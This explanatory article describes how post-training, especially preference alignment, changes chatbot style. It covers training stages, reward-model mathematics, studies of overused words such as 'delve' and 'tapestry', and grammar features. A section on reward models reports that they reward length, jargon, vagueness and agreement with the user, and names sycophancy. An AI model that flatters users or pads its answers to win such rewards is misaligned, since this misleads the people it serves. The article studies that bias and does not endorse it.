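# How preference alignment shapes the style and content of chatbot-generated text

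## How chatbots are trained and how the effect on style is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. All later training is called *post-training* and produces the *aligned model* that people chat with, which developers often label "instruct" or "chat". One part of post-training is *preference alignment*, which trains the model on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. Raters respond to how an answer is written as well as what it says, so this training can change the vocabulary, grammar, length, layout and tone of a model's answers, and how firmly it states claims.

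*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues it with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to John McCain, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, among other topics. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the right name, but the base model's text reads like scraps of a web page, while the aligned model's reads like a reply to a question, even though the prompt was not phrased as one.

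### The stages of training

During **pretraining**, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Nobody rates its predictions, because the right answer is the token that actually came next in the document. A pretrained model therefore treats a prompt as the start of a document. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. The Allen Institute has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so their development is unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, including web pages and academic PDFs.

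**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) applies the same next-token calculation to example answers, counting only the model's errors on the answer and not those on the user's prompt. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the field, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them human-written. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2.15 million prompts, and other models wrote many of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older datasets with answers from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is itself an aligned model, so imitating its answers can pass on a style that another developer's preference training produced.

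In the next stage, **preference alignment**, judgments can come from paid annotators or from users. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes annotators who work through specialist vendors, on contracts of perhaps six weeks, and follow long written instructions that set out priorities and corner cases. They typically see two answers to one prompt and mark a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers usually reduce to "chosen" and "rejected". Users supply judgments when an app shows them two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button, though not every developer trains on those clicks. A chosen answer only has to be judged better than the alternative, so even two wrong answers can make a useful pair.

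The rater is often another language model. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers can give the rater a written principle and ask which answer fits it better. Some pairs need no rater. To teach a model to obey a constraint such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can generate one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then label the first poem as the chosen answer.

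Olmo 3 takes this furthest. For many of its pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a tiny model of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B). For others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The first attempt at GPT-4.1 judging brought no gain over the team's older preference data, and Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the competing answers were all too good to differ usefully. Scores rose once the team added weak models to the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. "Human feedback" can therefore be a misleading name, because the preferences behind a chatbot's style may come from a model's judgments or from a guess that bigger models write better answers. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest commercial chatbots is unknown.

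**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** rewards the model for outputs that a program can verify, such as a correct solution to a math problem, code that passes its tests, or a reply that keeps to a word limit. These checks don't measure taste, but in practice taste still influences this stage of training. The Olmo 3 team mixed in ordinary chat prompts and had a language model score the replies. When they trained on instruction-following checks alone, scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judges the quality of chat answers, tended to fall as instruction-following scores rose.

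The three recipes below show how the quantities and the judges have changed.

| Recipe | Example answers | Preference judgments | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 10,000, mostly human-written | people's comparisons on about 33,000 prompts | none |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million, mostly model-written | about 1 million pairs, with a model as judge | about 10,000 prompts |
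| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2.15 million prompts | 260,000 prompts, with pairs from a large and a small model or from a GPT-4.1 judge | math, code and instruction checks, plus a model judge for chat |

AlpacaEval also gives a rough idea of what each stage contributes. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 42.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 69.7 after preference alignment and 59.8 at the end. Preference alignment is where its answers became much more attractive to a model judge, and the last stage gave some of that back. (The score does not reveal which features of the answers did the attracting.)

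This order of stages is no longer standard. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. The recipe for Kimi K3 uses nine specialists, and the one for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses more than ten.

### From choices to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference alignment, developers turn the pile of choices into a number. They take a language model and replace its output with a single score, r, for a given prompt and answer. This is the *reward model*. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

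P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. A wins 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 52.5% if its score is 0.1 higher, 73% if it is 1 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

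expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of its starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. For each answer that π generates, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀, and then average over answers. An answer that has become twice as probable as it was at the start contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

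The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a chatbot trained to maximize the score without the penalty ends up producing text that scores well but reads badly. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward. The objective has an exact solution, which shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the pairs to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

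Preference training rewards a whole answer, while supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token. This matters for style because a single preference label covers the correct fact, the friendly opening and the bulleted list without separating them.

### What researchers count

Much of the work on chatbot grammar uses a list of features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes 67 of them, including average word length, past tense, first-person pronouns, passives and "downtoners" such as *barely* and *slightly*. Software labels each word's part of speech, counts the features and reports a rate per 1,000 tokens.

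Researchers use these features to compare *registers*, the varieties of language that suit different situations. A lab report might have "Heating produced a color change" where a text message has "I warmed it up and it went blue". *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) applied the Biber list to language models. Reinhart described register to Johndrow, in the Carnegie Mellon University news article *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, as the way people adapt their writing and speech to the situation.

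A *nominalization* is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "reduction" from "reduce" or "robustness" from "robust". "The committee decided to reduce costs" has none, while "the committee's decision on cost reduction" has two. Nominalizations pack information tightly, so they are much more common in academic prose than in conversation.

A *hedge* limits the writer's commitment to a claim, as *may* does in "the drug may reduce pain." Biber uses the term more narrowly, classing phrases like *almost* and *something like* as hedges but *may* as a modal verb, so a paper that reports fewer "hedges" might not have counted *may* as one.

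These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the kind of text they come from. A density of nominalizations that is ordinary in a journal article would be very unusual in a film script, so *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares models with people separately for each dataset.

### The matched continuation

Showing that a chatbot overuses something requires knowing what a person would have written in the same place. Researchers usually use a *matched continuation*, in which a person, a base model and an aligned model each continue the same opening text. Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. Then they compared each model's text with the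 second human passage. Topic, genre and author stay roughly constant, so the remaining differences are mostly in the writing.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) used shorter openings of 75 to 100 tokens from essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human continuation's, because differences in length alone can distort many counts.

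The base model is what makes the test informative about post-training. Without it, a gap between chatbot and person could come from anywhere, including the pretraining data. One of the measurements by Anand and colleagues shows the point. They took each position in a text and found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of mostly pre-2023 writing. For scientific abstracts the average run was 12.2 words in the human text, 8.8 in the base models' text and 6.3 in the aligned models' text. A comparison of people and chatbots alone would have put the entire drop down to "AI". (The human figure is also somewhat flattering, since the collection includes the dataset behind those very abstracts. The step from 8.8 to 6.3 does not have that problem.)

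This requirement rules out most commercial chatbots. Reinhart and colleagues could compare Llama 3 before and after post-training, but they had no untuned version of GPT-4o. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), davinci-002 was the last available OpenAI model of its family without reinforcement learning. Some developers of open models also withhold their base models, as with Qwen 3 32B. Direct evidence of how post-training affects style therefore comes mainly from open models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Olmo. Extending these findings to the leading chatbots is reasonable, but it is still an inference.

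The test also has practical flaws because base and aligned models do not respond well to the same prompt. A base model may copy boilerplate when given an instruction, and an aligned model may open with "Sure! Here is..." when given raw text. Anand and colleagues therefore gave each kind of model its own prompt. For a news story, the base model received only the opening of the article, while the aligned model received a summary and a shorter piece of the opening, about 50 tokens. This is a sensible compromise, but the aligned model had less human prose to imitate and more information about the content, which could explain some of the measured gap.

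Odd outputs also distort the counts. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model used the word "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, partly because it sometimes wrote "Here is the continuation of the text". Its base version overused "Deborah" by the same factor, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. The main collection also lost almost a third of its texts to refusals and answers too short to use.

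Some base models have also been trained on chatbot-style text. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instruction data in the last part of base training, and newer base models may have trained on text from other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats davinci-002 as a relatively clean example for this reason. Exposure to such text would tend to shrink the stylistic gap between a base model and its aligned version, so a small gap in a recent model is weak evidence that post-training didn't change its style.

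The main weakness of comparing a base model with an aligned model is that the gap between them mixes the effects of every post-training stage, so it does not by itself show that preference alignment is the cause. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's answers could produce much the same prose. Aligned models are also trained in different ways. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* lists Llama 3.1 as having gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Apertus as having used a different preference method, and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 as having also learned from a larger teacher model. Reinhart and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the cause of the differences more precisely, because developers do not publish the details.

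Researchers can get closer to the cause in two ways. They can compare versions of a model saved after each training stage, which is possible with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Such comparisons have been used, for example, to trace the loss of variety in answers. Researchers can also ask raters to judge the text. In an experiment reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people chose between variants of a text, and 52.4% of the time they picked the one with more of the words that chatbots overuse. The margin is small, but the result is direct evidence about people's preferences, which comparing base and aligned models cannot provide.

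## How small rater preferences become strong habits

Lambert derives the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective in full, and the core of the argument takes a few lines. Expected reward and KL divergence are both averages over the answers y that the model π generates, so the objective is a single average:

average over π of [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the constant Z that makes the results add up to 1. This gives a new set of probabilities, π*:

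π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective makes π₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). For two answers A and B, the constant Z drops out:

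π*(A) / π*(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in a few words, the model starts out equally likely to write either, and raters choose version A 52.4% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. At β = 1, the trained model would write A 52.4% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives 0.96, which raises the odds to about 2.6 to 1, so the model writes A 72% of the time. At β = 0.05, it writes A 87% of the time. If the model had started out writing A only 10% of the time, it would end up writing it 23% of the time at β = 0.1 and 43% at β = 0.05.

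This calculation doesn't depend on why the raters split 52.4 to 47.6. Everyone might lean slightly towards A, or a bare majority might love it while the rest can't stand it. The chatbot develops the same habit in both cases, but in the second, nearly half the raters get much less of what they wanted.

This example is idealized. It indicates the direction of the effect and how steeply it depends on β, but its percentages are not forecasts. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and a reward model may miss or exaggerate such a slight preference. Real answers also differ in hundreds of ways at once, so a favored word competes with everything else that raters reward. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, though it lowers the rejected one more, and some of the freed probability may go to text that no rater ever saw.

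### Do raters like the words that chatbots overuse?

The 52.4% comes from *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University. To list words that post-training had made more common, they first had the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. *Nuanced* appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the aligned model's. The verb *underscore* went from 4.3 to 124.9, and *firstly* from 2.4 to 119.2.

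The increase for *nuanced* is more than 8,000%, but the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, so the exact figure means little. A few words are on the list by accident, such as *radar*, which appears because some of the abstracts were about radar and only the aligned model stayed on the subject. The list as a whole still looks sound. The aligned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did in the second halves of their abstracts.

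To test whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward had the aligned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and threw out any that contained one of 21 words, such as *delve*, that readers might have learned to associate with chatbots. They scored each remaining version by adding up how much post-training had raised the rate of each of its words. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and they used the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score.

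They recruited 400 raters online, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in those regions. Almost half failed the quality checks: 158 missed an instruction hidden in the text, 18 answered implausibly fast, and 11 completed too few items. The 52.4% figure comes from 4,039 ratings by the remaining 213 people.

Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, based on a chi-square test (p < 0.01). That test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but the significance test they report for it compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The standard error in that model works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%.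 Amplification widens the uncertainty. At β = 0.1, a preference within that interval would lead a chatbot to write the favored version anywhere from 43% to 90% of the time. The experiment suggests a small preference, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained *nuanced*, the word that rose most, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, but it resembles an earlier result of theirs. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without typical chatbot words. They found no significant preference overall, but people preferred the other abstract when *delve* appeared in the first sentence. Readers may have come to associate these words with chatbots and now mark them down, in which case raters recruited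 today cannot reproduce the tastes of the people whose choices trained the earlier models. Alternatively, raters may never have liked *nuanced* in particular, and its rise may have another cause.

### The pull of familiar text

Raters may also have a broader leaning that has nothing to do with individual words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor a conventional answer over an unusual one that is just as good. Zhang and colleagues measure how conventional an answer is by the log-probability that a base model gives it, and they write the reward as

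r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers the last factor is the same, so training raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to open a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. Halving β raises the power to 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%, so the model uses its most common opening far more often than before, even though it is no better than the other two.

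To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with α at 0.57 according to one base model and 0.65 according to another. A typicality gap of one standard deviation multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.4. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. (GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those datasets, so the pattern is not confined to people.)

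However, the 0.57 cannot go directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer at β = 0.1, the power would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. Even 1.03 matters, because long answers differ greatly in total probability. Using the same arithmetic as the 52.4% example, rater odds of 1.4 to 1 would become about 30 to 1 in the ideal chatbot. It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to familiarity, because more predictable answers may also be clearer or more fluent, and matching answers on correctness would not remove those differences.

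The theory fits the sameness of chatbot fiction quite well. When asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye," a chatbot in the study produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. The theory fits the vocabulary less well, because raising the base model's probabilities to a power should mostly favor what the base model already writes often, and Llama's base version hardly ever wrote *nuanced*. Some more specific preference, or some other stage of training, must explain such words. Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some datasets produce more varied text than the text they are supposed to resemble.

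### Where reward models depart from people

A reward model can value some features more than the raters do because those features happened to accompany the chosen answers in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Each pair had one answer with the feature exaggerated and one without. Four reward models scored 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

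The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models' scores were thus nearly neutral on jargon, which most people disliked, and near-neutral scoring is enough to let jargon persist. People could also answer "tie", while numerical scores are almost never equal, so part of each gap comes from how the question was asked. Still, across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

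The training data offers a partial explanation. All four reward models were trained on the same preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. This preference is weak and may not be for jargon itself, since expert answers contain more technical terms and also tend to be better. The raters' choices don't directly show a reward model which of the two they cared about. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* analyzes the same problem for DPO and related methods, and finds that they come to rely on such incidental features at the population level, so collecting more of the same data would not fix it.

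Different training data can reduce these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new pairs of answers in which the rejected answer was longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon. The models' rate of choosing the jargon-heavy answer fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure, and the rate for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. This is good evidence that the distortion comes from the data, although the team did not train a chatbot on the corrected scores. The problem has also persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models.

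### Other possible sources of the style

Amplified preferences are only one possible explanation for chatbots' word choices. The evidence is poor for the simplest alternative, that chatbots use these words because their pretraining text does. Juzek and Ward found that their 21 chatbot words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in abstracts written by GPT-3.5. They also measured how predictable GPT-3.5's abstracts were to Llama 2. These were about as predictable as human abstracts to the base version (an entropy of 1.63 per word against 1.62, where lower means more predictable), but clearly more predictable to the chat version (0.89 against 1.05). Post-training had evidently moved Llama 2 towards GPT-3.5's way of writing, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from preference training and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

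Supervised fine-tuning is a more serious rival explanation, because a model can also exaggerate patterns it learns by imitation. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on human feedback on essays, without preference data. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the model's, and the model used a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary within each type of comment. Juzek and Ward attribute the word gap in Llama 3.2 to preference training partly because nobody had shown that instruction tuning causes overuse. The essay-feedback result weakens that argument, although it concerns questions rather than words like *nuanced*.

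The versions of Tülu 3 saved after each training stage suggest that supervised fine-tuning and DPO both reduce variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. Each stage roughly halved the diversity score, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 10.8% after DPO.

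Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate DPO's effect, because DPO was applied to a fine-tuned model and might have had a different effect from another starting point. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing five training routes, including fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and routes that put reinforcement learning before or after DPO. The paper is about values, but the same design would suit a study of style.

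**Other chatbots' output** now makes up much of the data for supervised fine-tuning because, Lambert writes, strong models produce better answers than most people can supply at scale. This output can bring another developer's style with it, as with Olmo 3's GPT-4.1 answers. Preference data can also carry over a style, because models such as GPT-4 tend to favor long answers and answers like their own. Lambert thinks that where they did the rating, the "chosen" answers are slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one that writes like it. A new model trained on such pairs can pick up that style even if its developer never asks people what style they prefer.

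Some newer recipes copy even more directly. In classic *distillation*, a student model learns to match the probability a teacher model gives to every possible next token, not just the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher gives *underscores* a 30% chance where a person would usually write *shows*, the student learns to give it about the same chance. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with recent versions of this method.

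Training on other models' output explains how a style spreads better than how it began. InstructGPT learned mostly from human-written examples, and Lambert dates reliable model-written training data to the arrival of GPT-4, by which time GPT-3.5 was already overusing *delve*. Repeated training on a model's own output can eliminate rare styles, but Lambert argues that developers largely avoid this by mixing in human text, using several different teacher models and filtering out duplicates.

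AI raters could strengthen the original mechanism. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. A human judgment costs a dollar or more, and one from a leading model costs less than a cent. In the amplification formula, inconsistent choices pull the split towards 50–50 and shrink the reward gap, while a judge that consistently picks the same kind of answer widens it. If the judge does so 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the optimum raises them to the tenth power, about 59,000 to 1. No real training run would get that far, but because of this amplification, a steady bias in a model judge is more of a concern than an erratic one in a crowd of people.

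*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favor features such as lists and bold text. It can also be unclear whether people or models made the choices in a preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in their reward models' training data as human, while *Verbalized Sampling* classes the same family of datasets as a hybrid.

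The last candidate is who the raters are. A popular theory traces *delve* to Nigerian English, on the assumption that Nigerian raters rewarded a word they use themselves. Juzek and Ward checked their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples national varieties of English, and did not find them especially common in any variety. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, so a rare word might barely appear, and the check is weak evidence either way.

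Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have picked up a change under way among younger speakers. Or raters who skim unfamiliar text for pay may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. The researchers' 2025 experiment had no comparison group from the United States or Europe and did not vary the time pressure, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

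Evidence from other languages suggests that an explanation based on one English dialect is incomplete. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news writing and found that the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers a possible reason. If preference training happens largely in English, a chatbot writing in another language may use translations or formal near-equivalents of the English words it favors.

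## Word choice and grammar

Reinhart and colleagues counted Biber features in their matched continuations and found that all four aligned models differed from human usage in the same direction, towards dense, noun-heavy prose. The two GPT-4o models differed most.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Checking her watch*, she left." | 5.3 times |
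| "That" clause as subject | "*That he resigned* surprised nobody." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization | "reduction", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "a *clear and simple* rule" | 1.9 times |
| Agentless passive | "The window was broken." | about half |

The aligned models used participial clauses roughly 2 to 5 times as often as humans did, and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often, although the prompts asked for the style of the original text and many originals were speech, scripts or fiction. A participial clause adds an action without giving it its own tense. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Llama 3 70B Instruct used four nominalizations in one sentence about environmental schemes: *deforestation*, *destruction*, *pollution* and *consumption*.

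The Llama base models used these features at close to human rates. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models mostly deviated from human usage in the same ways, so size had little effect. Use of other features varied by model family. Both GPT-4o models used more downtoners than people did, while every Llama model, base or aligned, used fewer.

The differences in vocabulary are larger. GPT-4o used *camaraderie* 162 times as often as people did, *tapestry* 155 times, *intricate* 119 times and *underscore* 107 times. A word that people seldom use can reach such a ratio with few appearances, but these words were also common in absolute terms. *Tapestry* appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations and *amidst* in 27%. Neither would look odd in a novel, but the original texts also included news stories and academic articles. The aligned Llama models overused some of the same words less strongly,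 with the larger model using *camaraderie* 24 times as often as people did. The base models' most overused words, such as *bananas*, *paperback* and *Rambo*, seem to reflect what the texts happened to be about.

Classifiers can distinguish the base models' text from human text even though the models' average feature rates are roughly human. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on the Biber features to separate human text from one model's text at a time. A logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each feature, was right about 75% of the time for the Llama base models and well over 90% for the aligned ones. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, typically reached 93% to 98%. The base models combined features in ways that people don't.

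### Scoring every word

Researchers compiling earlier lists of chatbot words had to remove accidental entries by hand. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, instead used two scores that a program can calculate for every word. They gave the base and aligned versions of six models (Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5) the first halves of 42,000 biomedical abstracts from 2012 to 2021 to continue. They then took a 50-token window from the same relative position in each second half, human or generated. They recorded only whether a word occurred in the window, so a document that repeats one name hundreds of times can't distort the result.

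If c of R windows contain the word, its prevalence is ℓ = (c + ½) / (R + 1). The small additions keep the rate of a very rare word from being exactly zero. The *Lexical Alignment Score* (LAS) is the gap between a model and people:

LAS = ℓ(model) − ℓ(human)

A word found in 18% of a model's windows and 10% of the human ones scores 0.08. The *Triangulated Preference Shift* (TPS) brings in the base model to find overuse that appeared after base training:

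TPS = min[ℓ(aligned) − ℓ(human), ℓ(aligned) − ℓ(base)] − max[0, ℓ(base) − ℓ(human)]

Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the aligned model's. The aligned model's rate is 0.10 above the human rate and 0.08 above the base model's, and the base model's rate is 0.02 above the human rate. TPS is therefore min(0.10, 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.06. This is lower than the actual rise of 0.08 since base training because the formula subtracts the base model's excess a second time, which makes the score conservative. If the base model had used the word in 18% of windows, TPS would be −0.06, even though post-training had made the word slightly more common.

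Despite its name, the score covers all of post-training, not just preference alignment.

Averaged over the six aligned models, *these* has the highest LAS, at 0.162. The highest-ranked nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are, in order, *suggest*, *finding*, *furthermore*, *such*, *research*, *additionally*, *further*, *study* and *highlight*, with *crucial* and *enhance* somewhat lower. The TPS ranking starts with *to* before a verb (0.130), *these* (0.112) and *this* (0.085), followed by many of the same content words. *Suggest* is not in the TPS top 20. Aligned models overuse it by 0.093 and base models by 0.096, so the overuse does not come from post-training.

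Neither ranking has a word as colorful as *tapestry* near the top, mostly because LAS and TPS subtract rates, while Reinhart and colleagues divided them. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that the aligned model uses *nuanced* about 51 times per million words. At that rate, the word would appear in only about 0.26% of 50-token windows and add 0.0026 to its LAS score, about a sixtieth of the score for *these*. *These* accounts for far more of the change in the text, although a reader is more likely to notice *nuanced*.

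### Words of Latin and French origin

English often has a plain Germanic word and a more formal one from Latin or French, such as *show* and *demonstrate*. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, tested whether post-training favors the more formal words. They used the same design of 42,000 abstracts and six model families, looked up the origins of content words in Wiktionary, and compared the shares of Romance words (from Latin, French and related languages) and Germanic words. With few exceptions, the share of Romance words, such as *enhance* and *nuanced*, rose from base to aligned model within each word class.

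Llama 3.1 was an exception because its total Romance share fell. The share rose among nouns and among adverbs, but both classes made up less of the aligned model's text. An invented example shows how this can lower the total. If 60% of content words are nouns and the rest are verbs, and 70% of the nouns and 40% of the verbs are Romance, the total is 58%. If both Romance shares rise by two points but nouns fall to 45% of content words, the total drops to 55.5%.

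Ming and colleagues suggest that aligned models may move towards a "language of prestige", since French came into English through the ruling class. This is plausible as a tendency, but several of the best-known chatbot words (*delve*, *underscore*, *highlight* and *furthermore*) have Germanic roots. The shift may be better described as a move towards formal words, which often happen to come from Latin.

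### Why aligned models can also look more human

Juzek and colleagues combined the word scores into a single measure of each model's distance from human usage (the root mean square of LAS over the words of a text). In five of the six families, the aligned model was closer to human usage than its base model was. On a further 8,400 abstracts, for example, post-training lowered the score from 0.0345 to 0.0317 for OLMo 2 and from 0.0329 to 0.0304 for Yi. Human text scores 0.0304 rather than zero because it also contains the words that models overuse and underuse. These results seem to contradict Reinhart and colleagues, who found the base models closer.

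The findings conflict less when the comparison is limited to similar models. Reinhart and colleagues tested base and aligned pairs only from Llama 3, and Llama 3.1 is the only family in which Juzek and colleagues also found the aligned model further from people than the base model (0.0338 against 0.0331).

When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, the aligned model's advantage reversed in four families and shrank in the other two, so the improvement comes largely from very common grammatical words. The base models' most overused words were *result*, *that*, *be*, *suggest* and *also*, some of which appear together in phrases like "these results suggest that". Post-training reduced the excess of *that* from 0.127 to 0.065. It also removed *result* and *be* from the 20 most overused words and added *furthermore* and *crucial*.

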